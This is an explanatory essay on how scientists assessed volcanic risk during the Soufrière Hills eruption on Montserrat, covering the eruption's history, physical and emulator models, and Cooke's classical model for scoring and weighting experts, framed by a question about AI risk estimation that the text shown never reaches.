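# How volcanologists at Montserrat combined eruption models with expert judgement, and whether AI risk estimation can do the same

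## The eruption and the question put to the scientists

The Soufrière Hills volcano occupies the south of Montserrat, a British territory in the Eastern Caribbean about 17 km long and 8 km wide. It began to erupt in July 1995, destroyed the island's capital, Plymouth, and continued to extrude lava, with pauses, until February 2010. No model could simulate the whole eruption. The scientists who advised the authorities used physical models for the parts they understood and filled the gaps with the judgements of experts whose accuracy they had tested. They then calculated the probabilities of events such as a large explosion within a year, or ten or more deaths. Researchers who try to quantify the risk of losing control over AI also lack a model of the whole process, and they too combine partial models with expert estimates.

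### How a lava dome kills

Magma at Montserrat is stiff with crystals and has lost much of its gas by the time it reaches the surface, so it piles up over the vent as a lava dome, a steep mound that can stand hundreds of metres high. When part of the dome collapses, the hot rock shatters and runs downhill as a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of gas, ash and rock that kills almost everyone in its path. The dense part of the flow stays in the valleys, but the dilute part, called the surge, can spill over the ridges on either side, so high ground next to a valley offers little protection.

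The volcano can also explode, with gas pressure driving a column of ash and rock kilometres into the air. Blocks land near the vent, while ash and pumice fall downwind and can collapse roofs. Material that falls back from the column can feed more pyroclastic flows. Sometimes the explosion escapes sideways, as at Mount St Helens in 1980, and the blast sweeps across ground that ordinary flows would miss. Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, concluded that only distance protects people from surges and large dome-collapse flows, but that a strong roof reduces the danger from falling ash.

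Two further hazards last longer. The ash on Montserrat contains 10 to 25% cristobalite, a form of crystalline silica that can cause silicosis, a chronic lung disease, in people who breathe it for years. Heavy rain also turns loose deposits into mudflows. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory warned in its *Morning Report* of 11 July 1997 that the mudflows can be extremely hot where the rain picks up fresh material.

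### Guadeloupe, 1976

In 1902 Montagne Pelée, on Martinique, destroyed the city of St Pierre and killed as many as 29,000 people, after political priorities had prevailed over public alarm. The authorities on neighbouring Guadeloupe had that disaster in mind when their own volcano, La Soufrière (which shares only a name with Montserrat's Soufrière Hills), became restless in 1976. That April the island's physics laboratory recorded 729 volcanic earthquakes, and people reported feeling 13 of them, according to a retrospective in OVSG-IPGP's *Bulletin mensuel* (2026). A major evacuation followed and lasted several months, but the expected eruption never developed.

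Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, reports that at the height of the crisis the scientists quarrelled in public with each other, with journalists and with politicians. Once the danger had passed, critics of many kinds, including other scientists, attacked their advice, and volcanology lost credibility. Aspinall uses the story to argue for his own remedy, so he has a stake in it, but the underlying difficulty is real. An evacuation that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been the right decision. If the chance of a deadly eruption is one in ten, about nine in ten such evacuations will look unnecessary. Advisers can defend themselves this way only if they stated the chance beforehand.

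In 1994, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use a formal procedure to give their opinions during a crisis. Each expert would give a separate assessment and a fixed rule would combine them, so the experts would not have to agree. Aspinall and Woo chose the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Its developers had built it for risk assessments at the European Space Agency.

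### The eruption

Aspinall and Woo soon had a case when, on 18 July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano began to vent steam explosively after some 400 years of quiet. In Discover Montserrat's *Volcano Still Active, But Creating New Opportunities for Montserrat, Says MVO Director*, Graham Ryan, the observatory's present director, points out that earthquakes shook the volcano in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s, and that scientists repeatedly warned that Plymouth was exposed. Much of the rebuilding after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 nevertheless took place there. *An Evaluation of HMG’s Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999) found no sign that British officials had planned for an emergency of this kind in an overseas territory.

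Lava reached the surface in November 1995. By the end of May 1997 the dome held about 65 million cubic metres and had filled its crater. For the first time it threatened the northern slopes, the villages there and the island's only airport beyond them. In one northern ravine the flows travelled farther almost every day, from 1 km on 2 June to 2.9 km on 5 June. On 17 June a flow ran about 4 km down another ravine, Mosquito Ghaut. The observatory issued four risk maps that month, each with a larger closed area.

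*Pyroclastic Flow Activity on 25 June 1997* (1997), the Montserrat Volcano Observatory staff's own account, gives a timeline of the day. A swarm of small earthquakes began at 03:00, the ground near the crater swelled and subsided, and small flows ran down Mosquito Ghaut between 06:00 and 08:00. All this fitted the pattern of the previous days. At 08:20 the police commissioner received advice that the checkpoints into the evacuated town of Plymouth could open for essential services. A second swarm started at 10:50, and the checkpoints closed again at 12:30. At 12:55 the north side of the dome collapsed.

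In 25 minutes, 4 to 5 million cubic metres of rock came down in three pulses. Loughlin, Calder and colleagues calculated in *Pyroclastic flows and surges generated by the 25 June 1997 dome collapse* that the three flow fronts travelled at average speeds of 15 to 22 metres per second. Loughlin, Baxter and colleagues established from survivors and witnesses, in *Eyewitness accounts of the 25 June 1997 pyroclastic flows and surges*, that the third pulse did most of the damage to infrastructure. The flows covered 4 square kilometres, damaged or destroyed 100 to 150 houses and stopped about 50 metres short of the sea. The Governor happened to be at the airport, whose staff got clear in under five minutes.

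The observatory's staff wrote afterwards that a large event "was not a surprise" and that the flows had gone largely where their hazard maps indicated. Their claim about location is fair, except that a small surge broke away westwards and travelled much further down the Belham valley than they would have expected from its volume. They could not predict the hour as accurately, as the opening of the checkpoints that morning shows.

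Nineteen people died. Published figures vary, but the primary documents all give 19 when the missing are counted with the confirmed dead. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's first account lists 8 dead and 11 missing, and its *Scientific Report 68* (1997), which covers the period to 5 July, lists 10 dead and 9 missing. Two years later, Clay and colleagues counted 19 confirmed fatalities. The figure of 20 goes back at least to a government spokesman who said within a week of the collapse that the toll "could be as high as 20", as The Independent reported, and none of these documents gives 21.

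According to Baxter and colleagues, all the dead had entered the exclusion zone, the part of the island closed to the public, against official advice. But a coroner's inquest into 18 of the deaths found that the continued operation of the airport in the preceding days, despite the rising activity, had contributed to them, according to Discover Montserrat's *Premier Meade Summarises Key Lessons Montserrat Learned from Lives Lost* (2025). Keeping an airport open within reach of the flows may have made the advice to stay away less persuasive.

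Flows reached the centre of Plymouth on 28 June and engulfed the town about two months after the deaths. The Independent reported that hot debris poured down the ravine through the middle of the town to the sea and set about 20 buildings on fire. The most violent explosive event came on 26 December 1997. By then about 90% of a population of over 10,000 had moved house at least once, and more than two-thirds had left the island.

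Domes grew and collapsed for another twelve years. Wadge, Voight and colleagues (2014), in *An overview of the eruption of Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, identify five phases of lava extrusion, the last from October 2009 to February 2010, and estimate that the eruption produced more than a cubic kilometre of magma in total.

### Who advised whom

Montserrat has had its own elected government since 1961, but the United Kingdom is responsible for managing the risks from the volcano and paid for nearly all of the emergency response. Both governments get scientific advice from two sources. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory (MVO) monitors the instruments, gives day-to-day advice and recommends changes in the official hazard level. A separate group of scientists meets periodically (for many years, about every six months) to judge what the volcano may do over the following months and how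 many people it might kill.

The two governments commissioned that group in 1997 as the Risk Assessment Panel. It later became the Scientific Advisory Committee on Montserrat Volcanic Activity (SAC), under the British Foreign Office. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) dates the change to 2003, while *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, a University of Bristol account of work by Aspinall and the volcanologist Steve Sparks, dates it to 2002. The difference matters little, because the group kept the same method from 1997 onwards so that officials could compare one assessment with the next. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that the division between observatory and committee is unusual, but argue that the committee adds independent experts with time to think further ahead. Aspinall has run the group's risk assessments since 1997, so he is defending an arrangement he is part of.

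### Why a description of the volcano was not enough

Most volcanic crises are short, and the authorities deal with them by evacuating a wide area and waiting. Montserrat had few places to move people to, and the eruption did not stop. Baxter and colleagues call the result "something akin to crisis micro-management", in which officials had to decide village by village who could stay, and where to put housing, a port and a hospital. Clay and colleagues note that the island's ministers preferred to avoid measures that would rule out a quick return to normal life. Any boundary drawn on the map would therefore do some harm, which somebody had to weigh against the danger from the volcano.

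A geologist's description of a fast-growing dome with high pressure beneath it does not show whether one village is twice as dangerous as the next or a hundred times. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Definition Of Boundary Limits and Volcanic Risk Map for Soufriere Hills Volcano* (September 1997) described the north as an "area with significantly lower risk" but gave no figure. The scientists had held an elicitation that August and September, which gave probabilities of casualties in the north from a sustained explosive eruption or an explosive surge. Decision makers who saw these probabilities still doubted whether they meant that the north was "safe". The need for a comprehensive assessment of the risk to the population had become increasingly clear since the volcano became more active in June, and the scientists met in Antigua that December to begin the first full one.

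Baxter and colleagues took their vocabulary from UNESCO. *Hazard* is the probability that a dangerous event affects a given area within a given period. *Vulnerability* is the proportion of what stands there that the event would destroy. *Risk* brings in what there is to lose:

risk = value × hazard × vulnerability

Suppose that 500 people live in a valley, that a pyroclastic flow has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it within a year, and that a flow would kill everyone. The average loss is 500 × 0.01 × 1 = 5 deaths a year. This is not a probability, and it doesn't show that nobody dies in 99 years out of 100 and 500 people die in the remaining one. Assessors therefore report individual risk, which is one person's chance of being killed, here 1 in 100 a year, and societal risk, which is the chance that a given number of people will be killed at once.

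The probabilities in such a calculation are degrees of belief. There is only one Soufrière Hills volcano and one coming year, in which a large collapse either happens or does not. An expert who gives a collapse a probability of one in five is reporting how strongly the evidence supports it, and should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. Aspinall warns against confusing this with a frequency, such as the share of 20-degree days on which it rains, which anyone can measure by counting enough days. Counts from other volcanoes inform the expert's belief but cannot determine it, because no other volcano is quite like this one.

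Some of the uncertainty is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. Nobody can know which way the wind will blow on the day of an explosion next spring, however much they study the volcano. The rest is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The conduit that feeds the dome has a definite shape, but in 1997 the scientists could not say whether it was a round pipe or a long crack, and their estimates of its cross-section were uncertain by as much as a factor of two. Better measurements can reduce epistemic uncertainty. It is also the more dangerous kind, because the effects of a wrong belief about the conduit do not average out over the years as the effects of the wind do.

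### The volcano today

No lava has emerged since February 2010, but the volcano is not dormant. About 5,000 people now live on the island. At its 30th meeting, from 24 to 28 November 2025, the SAC judged the unrest low and broadly similar to that of the year before, according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30*. Sulphur dioxide still escapes at about 300 tonnes a day. The ground is still swelling, though more slowly, and the vents on the dome are cooling. At other volcanoes, shallow gas pathways have sometimes sealed as they cooled, and steam explosions have followed. Such explosions can come without warning but would probably affect only the upper slopes. The committee thought pyroclastic flows were highly unlikely to reach the lower slopes without prior signs. No statement from a 31st meeting had been found by early December 2026.

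Discover Montserrat's report of Ryan's talk gives a 15.6% probability of significant volcanic activity within the next year and about a 48% probability of renewed activity over the next 30 years. These figures do not fit a constant rate. A 15.6% chance every year would give a chance of more than 99% over 30 years, while 48% over 30 years is equivalent to roughly 2% a year. Either the chance falls steeply the longer the volcano stays quiet, or the two percentages refer to different events.

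## What the physical models could and could not predict

In December 1997 the scientists could calculate fairly well where ash would land after an explosion of a given size. They also had equations for magma flowing up the conduit from the magma chamber to the surface, but could not measure the inputs. They had almost no physical model of when a dome would collapse or whether a much larger explosion would follow. Sparks and Aspinall (2004) sort the hazards in much the same way in *Volcanic Activity*. Both had worked on the problem as members of the Risk Assessment Panel, which Sparks chaired.

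### Ash and pumice fall

The column above an explosion draws in air and heats it, and so stays lighter than the atmosphere around it. It stops rising where its density matches that of the surrounding air, and there it spreads sideways. Plume theory gives the height H from the intensity M, which is the mass erupted per second, and from N, which measures how strongly the atmosphere resists vertical movement:

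H = constant × M^(1/4) × N^(−3/4)

The fourth root follows from the units. The column's supply of buoyancy is proportional to M and has units of m⁴/s³, while N has units of 1/s. The only way to combine them into a length is to divide the fourth root of the buoyancy supply by N to the power 3/4.

An explosion's intensity varies with the fourth power of its column's height, so an explosion 30 times as intense sends its column only about 2.3 times as high. The scientists took as their reference the explosion of 17 September 1996, which erupted about 7.5 million kg per second and reached about 13 km. For an explosion 30 times as intense, the rule gives a column of about 30 km, and the scientists estimated 34 km. The rule is less precise for estimating intensity from height. Observers put the 1996 column between 11.5 and 14 km, and that range alone leaves the intensity uncertain by a factor of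 more than two.

Aubry, Engwell and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights Into the Relationship Between Mass Eruption Rate and Volcanic Column Height*, compared column height and intensity in 130 eruptive events. The best exponent was 0.226 when they predicted height from intensity, and equivalent to 0.283 when they predicted intensity from height. For a 30-fold increase in intensity, these exponents give columns 2.2 and 2.6 times as high, so the theoretical 0.25 holds up well. They detected no clear effect of wind on column height, although some theories predict one.

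Wind matters far more for where the fragments land. A fragment that falls from 13 km at 10 metres per second takes about 22 minutes to reach the ground, and a steady wind of the same speed carries it 13 km in that time. Over Montserrat, the winds between 6 and 18 km usually blow east or west. They blow towards the north or north-west, where most people lived, only about 10% of the year. The scientists could therefore treat the wind as a random variable with a known distribution. They allowed an error of 20% in their estimates of ash thickness. They allowed 50% in the number of large fragments, because they knew of only two studies that had measured it.

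The scientists had time to work through only three combinations of explosion and wind in detail. Costanza Bonadonna and colleagues later did the calculation by computer. They modelled ash mainly from explosions and dome collapses, because these produced most of what fell between 1995 and 1999, according to *Tephra fallout in the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (2002). Sparks and Aspinall write that the team adjusted the model until it matched the measured ash thicknesses, then ran a three-year scenario several hundred times with winds drawn from daily records. The resulting maps showed the probability that ash would exceed 12 kg per square metre (about 1 cm), at which crops commonly fail, or 120 kg (about 10 cm), at which roofs may start to collapse.

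These probabilities are conditional on the team's assumptions that the volcano would go on behaving much as it had in 1996–1998, and that rain or sweeping would clear the ash between falls. The maps don't show how likely the volcano was to behave that way, so somebody still had to estimate that.

### Magma rising through the conduit

The simplest model treats the conduit as a round pipe full of thick liquid:

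Q = πr⁴ΔP / (8ηL)

Q is the volume of magma that flows through the pipe per second, r is the pipe's radius and L is its length. η is the magma's viscosity, or resistance to flow. ΔP is the driving pressure, which is the pressure in the chamber minus the pressure needed to support the weight of the magma above.

In December 1997 the scientists could only narrow ΔP to between about 4 and 20 megapascals (one megapascal is about ten times atmospheric pressure). It takes about 4 megapascals to push magma to the top of a dome 250 metres high, and at about 20 the rocks around the chamber would probably break. This range alone makes Q uncertain by a factor of five.

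The uncertainty in the conduit's cross-section, which they put at 1,000 to 1,500 square metres to within a factor of two, matters more than the uncertainty in pressure. Flow varies with r⁴, and so with the square of the area, which means that doubling the area quadruples the flow and halving it cuts the flow to a quarter. Combined with the uncertainty in pressure, this gives an 80-fold range in flow. The conduit's shape is also unknown. A crack 5 metres wide and 200 metres long has the same area as a pipe 36 metres across, but at the same pressure it carries only about a twentieth as much magma, because much more of the magma drags against the walls.

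Viscosity makes prediction harder still. Magma loses gas and solidifies as it rises, and its viscosity may increase more than a billionfold. Suppose a round conduit is 5 km long, with a cross-sectional area of 1,000 square metres and a driving pressure of 10 megapascals. If gas-rich magma with a viscosity of 150,000 pascal-seconds filled the whole conduit, it would flow at about 530 cubic metres per second, enough to rebuild the dome of May 1997 in a day and a half. If the magma were a billion times more viscous throughout, the flow would be about 17 cubic metres *a year*.

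Neither extreme is realistic, because the viscosity changes along the conduit and the stiff magma near the top resists the flow most. The volcano's actual rates, typically a few cubic metres per second, lie within that enormous range, but the pipe-flow law cannot narrow it without better inputs. Sparks and Aspinall doubt that conduit models can ever be very accurate.

### Cycles of pressure and dome growth

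The conduit models did better at explaining why the eruption came in pulses. In *Nonlinear dynamics of lava dome extrusion*, Melnik and Sparks (1999) added gas loss and crystal growth to the pipe-flow law. Crystals take time to grow, so if magma rises slightly faster, fewer form on the way up, and the magma stays runnier and rises faster still. When the magma slows down, more crystals form and make it stiffer, which slows it further.

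When the pressure in the chamber exceeded that of the surrounding rock by less than about 10 megapascals, the model allowed several steady flow rates under the same conditions. A dome could grow until its weight switched the flow from a fast rate to a slow one, and then almost stop growing until the chamber pressure recovered. If a collapse removed that weight, the dome could start growing rapidly again. In this pressure range, a 20% change in the width of the conduit could change the flow more than tenfold, whereas the pipe-flow law predicts only a twofold change. The actual extrusion rate at Montserrat varied by a factor of more than 50.

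This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Melnik and Sparks adjusted the poorly known constants for crystal growth and viscosity until the curve fitted. Before they included crystal growth, the model matched an observed starting rate of 1.8 cubic metres per second but predicted a dome about 600 metres high, when the real one had stopped at about 120. They acknowledge the adjustment and claim general insight into such eruptions. They also warn that behaviour can become "inherently unpredictable" under some circumstances, which better measurements would not fix.

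Wylie, Voight and Whitehead (1999), in *Instability of Magma Flow from Volatile-Dependent Viscosity*, looked at shorter cycles. In 1996 and 1997, instruments that measure ground tilt showed the volcano swelling and subsiding with periods of 3 to 30 hours. Their model divides the conduit into a lower part with elastic walls, which stores magma under pressure, and an upper part 400 metres long, where the magma loses gas and stiffens. Magma enters the lower part at a constant 10 cubic metres per second, and pressure builds whenever it escapes through the top more slowly than that.

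In their worked example, the pressure starts at its minimum, with stiff magma plugging the upper conduit. After four hours the pressure reaches about 9 megapascals, and the plug begins to move faster. Fresh, gas-rich magma follows it into the upper conduit and lowers the resistance, so the flow keeps accelerating after the pressure has peaked. Magma now leaves faster than it enters, so the pressure drops, and the remaining magma has time to lose its gas and stiffen again. The cycle takes 12 hours, well within the observed range.

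However, the cycle appears only if the loss of gas raises the resistance of the upper conduit at least 30-fold. Wylie and colleagues used about 270, from the middle of earlier estimates that ranged from about 45 to 1,800. At 45 the oscillation almost vanishes. They also assumed a conduit 20 metres across, while Melnik and Sparks had assumed 30. That difference alone changes the flow fivefold in the pipe-flow law, yet both models could match the observations they were built to explain.

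The cyclic pattern of activity mattered more for day-to-day warnings than the equations did. Voight and colleagues (1999), in *Magma flow instability and cyclic activity at Soufriere Hills*, concluded that the cycles allowed short-term forecasts of when the volcano would become active and how explosively. The observatory's scientists had found the same, but they had seen each pattern break down after a few days or weeks. The cycles also didn't show how big the next collapse would be. On 25 June 1997, the fatal collapse came after the second swarm of earthquakes, though the first had been followed by only small flows.

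Explosions also came at fairly regular intervals for a while. In the month from 22 September 1997 the volcano exploded 75 times, on average every 9.5 hours. Charles Connor and colleagues, whose work Sparks and Aspinall summarise, found that the probability of waiting longer than t hours for the next explosion closely followed a simple curve:

P(wait longer than t) = 1 / (1 + (t/9)⁴)

Connor's curve gives a 50% chance of waiting more than 9 hours for the next explosion and about a 6% chance of waiting more than 18. It fits the idea that gas builds up pressure after each explosion while some of it leaks away, so that an explosion becomes less likely again after a long wait. *Transient dynamics of vulcanian explosions and column collapse* (Clarke and colleagues, 2002) also reports simulations in which leakage over about 10 hours could determine the style of an explosion. But Connor's curve came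 from a month of explosions, so nobody could have used it to forecast the first of them.

*Periodic behavior in lava dome eruptions* (Barmin, Melnik and Sparks, 2002) modelled the alternation between active and quiet periods, over months to years, as the refilling and draining of a magma chamber. *Controls on conduit magma flow dynamics during lava dome building eruptions* (Melnik and Sparks, 2005) found that the length of these cycles depends mainly on the chamber's volume, which was among the least well known quantities in 1997. Sparks, who helped build these models, and Aspinall call this kind of work hindcasting. They point out that a skilled modeller with many adjustable parameters can fit the past, but that other models could fit it equally well.

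### Collapses, blasts and larger explosions

Nobody could calculate when the dome would collapse, but the scientists had useful rules. Lava pushed out on one side of the dome usually sent flows down that side, and most large collapses came within hours or days of a surge in the extrusion rate. From May to December 1997 they came every six or seven weeks. Heavy rain could also set off a collapse, and the scientists could not have forecast those collapses months ahead without forecasting the rain. Rain brought down a large part of the dome on 3 July 1998, when the dome was not growing, and caused further collapses of 20 million cubic metres in March 2000 and 45 million in July 2001.

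Sideways blasts were even harder to predict. A landslide had triggered the one at Mount St Helens, so a model could at least start from the stability of the slope. But in 1997 the scientists admitted that they did not understand what had caused the 1951 blast at Mount Lamington in Papua New Guinea, and that this made the probability of a similar event particularly hard to estimate.

The volcanologists also had to consider an explosion 100 times as intense as the reference explosion, with 250 times the volume. They had found no sign of one on Montserrat in about 30,000 years. Worldwide, eruptions of that size happen about once every 25 years among some 1,500 volcanoes, or once in 37,500 years for an average volcano. The chance was probably higher for Soufrière Hills because it was already erupting. On the other hand, its magma contained 60 to 70% crystals, while the magmas that feed such explosions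 rarely have more than 35%. Lascar, in Chile, was a worrying precedent because it exploded with over ten times the reference intensity nine years after its dome appeared. In theory, stiff magma in a narrow conduit should make a very large explosion difficult, but nobody knew the stiffness or the width well enough to rule one out, so the experts had to weigh these facts themselves.

Kozono and Koyaguchi (2012), in *Effects of gas escape and crystallization on the complexity of conduit flow*, later identified two feedbacks that can turn dome growth into an explosive eruption. In both, a faster flow needs less pressure to sustain it, so once the flow speeds up it can keep accelerating. This explains how the change can happen, but estimating its probability for the following year would still require knowing how close the volcano was to the threshold.

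The best available guide to when the eruption would end was the record of other volcanoes. Sparks and Aspinall fitted a statistical distribution to the durations of 137 dome-building eruptions. In 2003, when the eruption had lasted 94 months, the distribution gave a 3% chance that it would stop within six months and a 50% chance that it would last 20 years or more in total. Only 15 of the 137 eruptions had lasted more than five years, and records are often vague about when an eruption ended.

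### Where a pyroclastic flow would go

Once a collapse begins, gravity and the shape of the ground largely determine where the dense part of the flow goes. An early computer model for Montserrat simulated flows moving downhill over a digital map of the island. The modellers adjusted its three friction parameters until the simulated flows matched real ones. In 2002 the panel used such simulations, and the measured relation between a flow's volume and the distance it travels, to conclude that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres towards the Belham valley would probably reach the lower part of the valley, and one of 10 million would reach the sea.

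Sparks and Aspinall point out that a collapse usually comes in several pulses, as on 25 June 1997, but surveyors can often measure only the total deposit afterwards. A modeller who treats the total as a single flow may get the friction wrong. The models also left out the surge. In 2004 there was still no quantitative model of how surges form and move, so the panel relied on judgement for surges, which had surprised the observatory in the Belham valley in 1997.

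TITAN2D, a later simulator, solves equations for the conservation of mass and momentum in a flow, averaged over its depth. The user chooses the volume, initial direction and friction, and the program calculates the flow's greatest depth at each point on the map. The program is too slow to calculate probabilities directly. According to *Prior distributions for Gaussian processes in computer model emulation and calibration* (2025), a run takes about 8 minutes on a desktop computer, and hazard work often needs 100,000 to a million runs. Run one after another, these would take 18 months to 15 years.

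### Emulators and the 2020 hazard maps

A statistical emulator avoids this problem. The modeller runs the simulator for a limited number of well-spread inputs and fits a smooth function through the results. If a flow of 5 million cubic metres leaves 1 metre of debris at a certain house and a flow of 7 million leaves 2 metres, the emulator might estimate 1.5 metres for a flow of 6 million, with a margin of error that grows with the distance from the nearest completed runs. The usual type, a Gaussian process, reproduces the completed runs exactly and gives new estimates in milliseconds. *RobustGaSP* (2018) describes an emulator for Montserrat that used 683 runs to cover a map of 23,040 cells.

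Spiller, Wolpert and colleagues (2020), in *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context*, used emulators to map the danger from the dome that still stands on the quiet volcano. They first had to estimate the probability of any flow. The volcano had produced between about 30 and 260 flows a year during the eruption, but none since 2013. Either the eruption had ended, or it continued at a far lower, unknown rate.

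Spiller and colleagues made forecasts without knowing the rate of flows. The forecast would be low if flows still came every year, because seven years of silence would then almost certainly mean that the eruption was over. It would also be low if flows came only once in a thousand years. The forecast is highest at a rate of about one flow in ten years, so they used that rate throughout to get a cautious upper bound on the forecast. They estimated the chance that the eruption had ended from the recorded durations of other dome-building eruptions. Their forecasts for 20 years or more ahead gave a probability of roughly 6 to 16% for at least one flow.

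To find out which places a flow would reach, they ran TITAN2D about 2,000 times, built an emulator for each point on a grid of southern Montserrat, and drew volumes at random from a distribution fitted to past flows. Each map then took about a minute on a laptop. The abstract gives the forecast periods as 5, 10 and 20 years, but the published results are for 1, 5 and 20. For Plymouth, the chances per million of a flow reaching the town were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

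| Assumed direction | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, towards the sea | 8.6 (0.012–62) | 32 (0.044–240) | 60 (0.071–440) |
| North-west | 260 (11–1,100) | 980 (43–4,200) | 1,800 (80–7,600) |
| All directions equally likely | 150 (9.4–630) | 580 (38–2,400) | 1,100 (66–4,400) |

With all directions equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 6,700 over one year and 1 in 900 over 20 years. The 20-year chance is only about seven times the one-year chance because the eruption may end in the meantime. The intervals are very wide, and the choice between east and north-west changes the result 30-fold. That choice is an assumption about the dome that TITAN2D can't supply. Spiller and colleagues suggest expert elicitation as one way to make it.

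Their one-year results were in line with the SAC's expert estimates. They called this reassuring but rightly declined to call it a validation. Two estimates of a very rare event can agree and both be wrong, especially when they draw on much of the same record.

More recent work has mainly made the calculations faster. *VPPE* (2025) describes an emulator for flows at Aluto volcano in Ethiopia that covers more than a million map cells. Fitting it to 3,864 TITAN2D runs took 3.3 hours, compared with 23.7 for the previous method, and the results were almost identical. *A Novel Deep Learning Approach for Emulating Computationally Expensive Postfire Debris Flows* (2025) uses a neural network instead of a Gaussian process, because Gaussian processes struggle when there are many inputs and the flow has complicated local features. But an emulator can at best reproduce its simulator, so if the simulator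 leaves out the surge, the emulator will too.

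## Scoring and weighting the experts with Cooke's classical model

The Montserrat scientists disagreed about the hazards that their physical models could not predict. When a committee argues until it agrees, rank and persistence may count for as much as knowledge. Averaging the experts' estimates avoids this, but gives people with poor judgement as much say as those with good judgement. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst can check. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the target questions, which nobody can answer yet.

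A 1999 review by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, which Aspinall cites, gave this idea some support. It found that simple mathematical rules for combining opinions did better than procedures in which the experts talk until they agree. Groups also tended to do better than single experts, though a group's best member sometimes outperformed it. The classical model still lets the experts discuss the evidence before they answer.

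### Three numbers for every question

For each uncertain quantity, such as the volume of the next large collapse, an expert states three values. In the expert's opinion, the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest value (the 5% quantile), a 50% chance of lying below the middle one (the median) and a 95% chance of lying below the highest (the 95% quantile). The outer two values enclose a 90% range. Together the three values mark off four intervals, which should contain the truth with these probabilities:

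p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Experts answer seed questions and target questions in the same form. The wording must specify the conditions each question assumes. If a question about next year's collapses leaves open whether the dome is still growing, some experts will assume it is and others will assume it is not. They will then seem to disagree about the volcano when they have only read the question differently.

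The scores determine only how much each expert's answers count, and the analyst does not change the answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers sometimes take "calibration" to mean that the analyst corrects the experts' answers, as one would correct a faulty gauge.

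### The calibration score

The formulas below come from Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. An expert answers N seed questions, and the analyst counts how many of the true answers fell in each of the four intervals. Dividing by N gives the shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The mismatch between these shares and p is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

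The mismatch is zero if the shares equal p, and grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable comes out at least as large as the value observed:

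calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p))

With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. An expert with exactly this result has a mismatch of zero and scores 1. If another expert's true answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, half of them lie outside the 90% ranges. The mismatch is then 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(5/9) = 0.511, and 2N·I is 40 × 0.511 = 20.4. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a value that large with a probability of about 0.00014, or about once in 7,000 tests.

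The score depends on the number of questions as well as on the expert. If the second expert answered 40 questions and the true answers fell 10, 10, 10 and 10, the score would drop to about 7 in a billion, although the expert's judgement would be no worse. With enough questions, every imperfect expert scores close to zero. To counter this, the analyst can reduce the *power* of the test by multiplying N in the formula by a fraction, so that at half power 20 answers count as 10.

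| True answers in the four intervals | What is wrong | Full power | Half power | One-third power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Ranges slightly too narrow | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges too wide | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | Medians too low | 0.033 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Ranges far too narrow | 0.00014 | 0.017 | 0.08 |

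Four misses out of 20 do little harm to the score, because chance alone often produces that many. The fourth row shows that the score also detects bias. That expert's 90% ranges contain 18 of the 20 true answers, as expected, but most of the answers lie above the expert's median estimates.

### The information score

An expert can be well calibrated and still be of little use if the ranges are very wide. The information score measures how narrow they are. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values, and the true answer if it is known, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. The background distribution treats every value in this range as equally likely. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale.) The score for one question is then

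information = p₁ ln(p₁/g₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/g₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/g₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/g₄)

where g₁ to g₄ are the fractions of the background range that the expert's four intervals take up. The expert's information score is the average over the questions.

Three imaginary experts estimate how many days an evacuation lasted. Carla's three values are 10, 60 and 110 days, Ann's are 40, 60 and 80, and Ben's are 50, 60 and 70. The values run from 10 to 110, so the background range is 0 to 120. Carla scores 0.02 because her answer hardly differs from the background. Ann scores 0.70 and Ben 1.31. Ben's range is half as wide as Ann's, which gives him nearly twice her score.

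Ben's information score would still be 1.31 if the evacuation had lasted 100 days, since only the calibration score penalises him for being wrong. In Cooke's formula, the information score does not depend on how close the expert's median comes to the truth, although Aspinall's chapter suggests that it partly does.

### From scores to a combined answer

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

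weight = calibration score × information score, if calibration score ≥ α; otherwise 0

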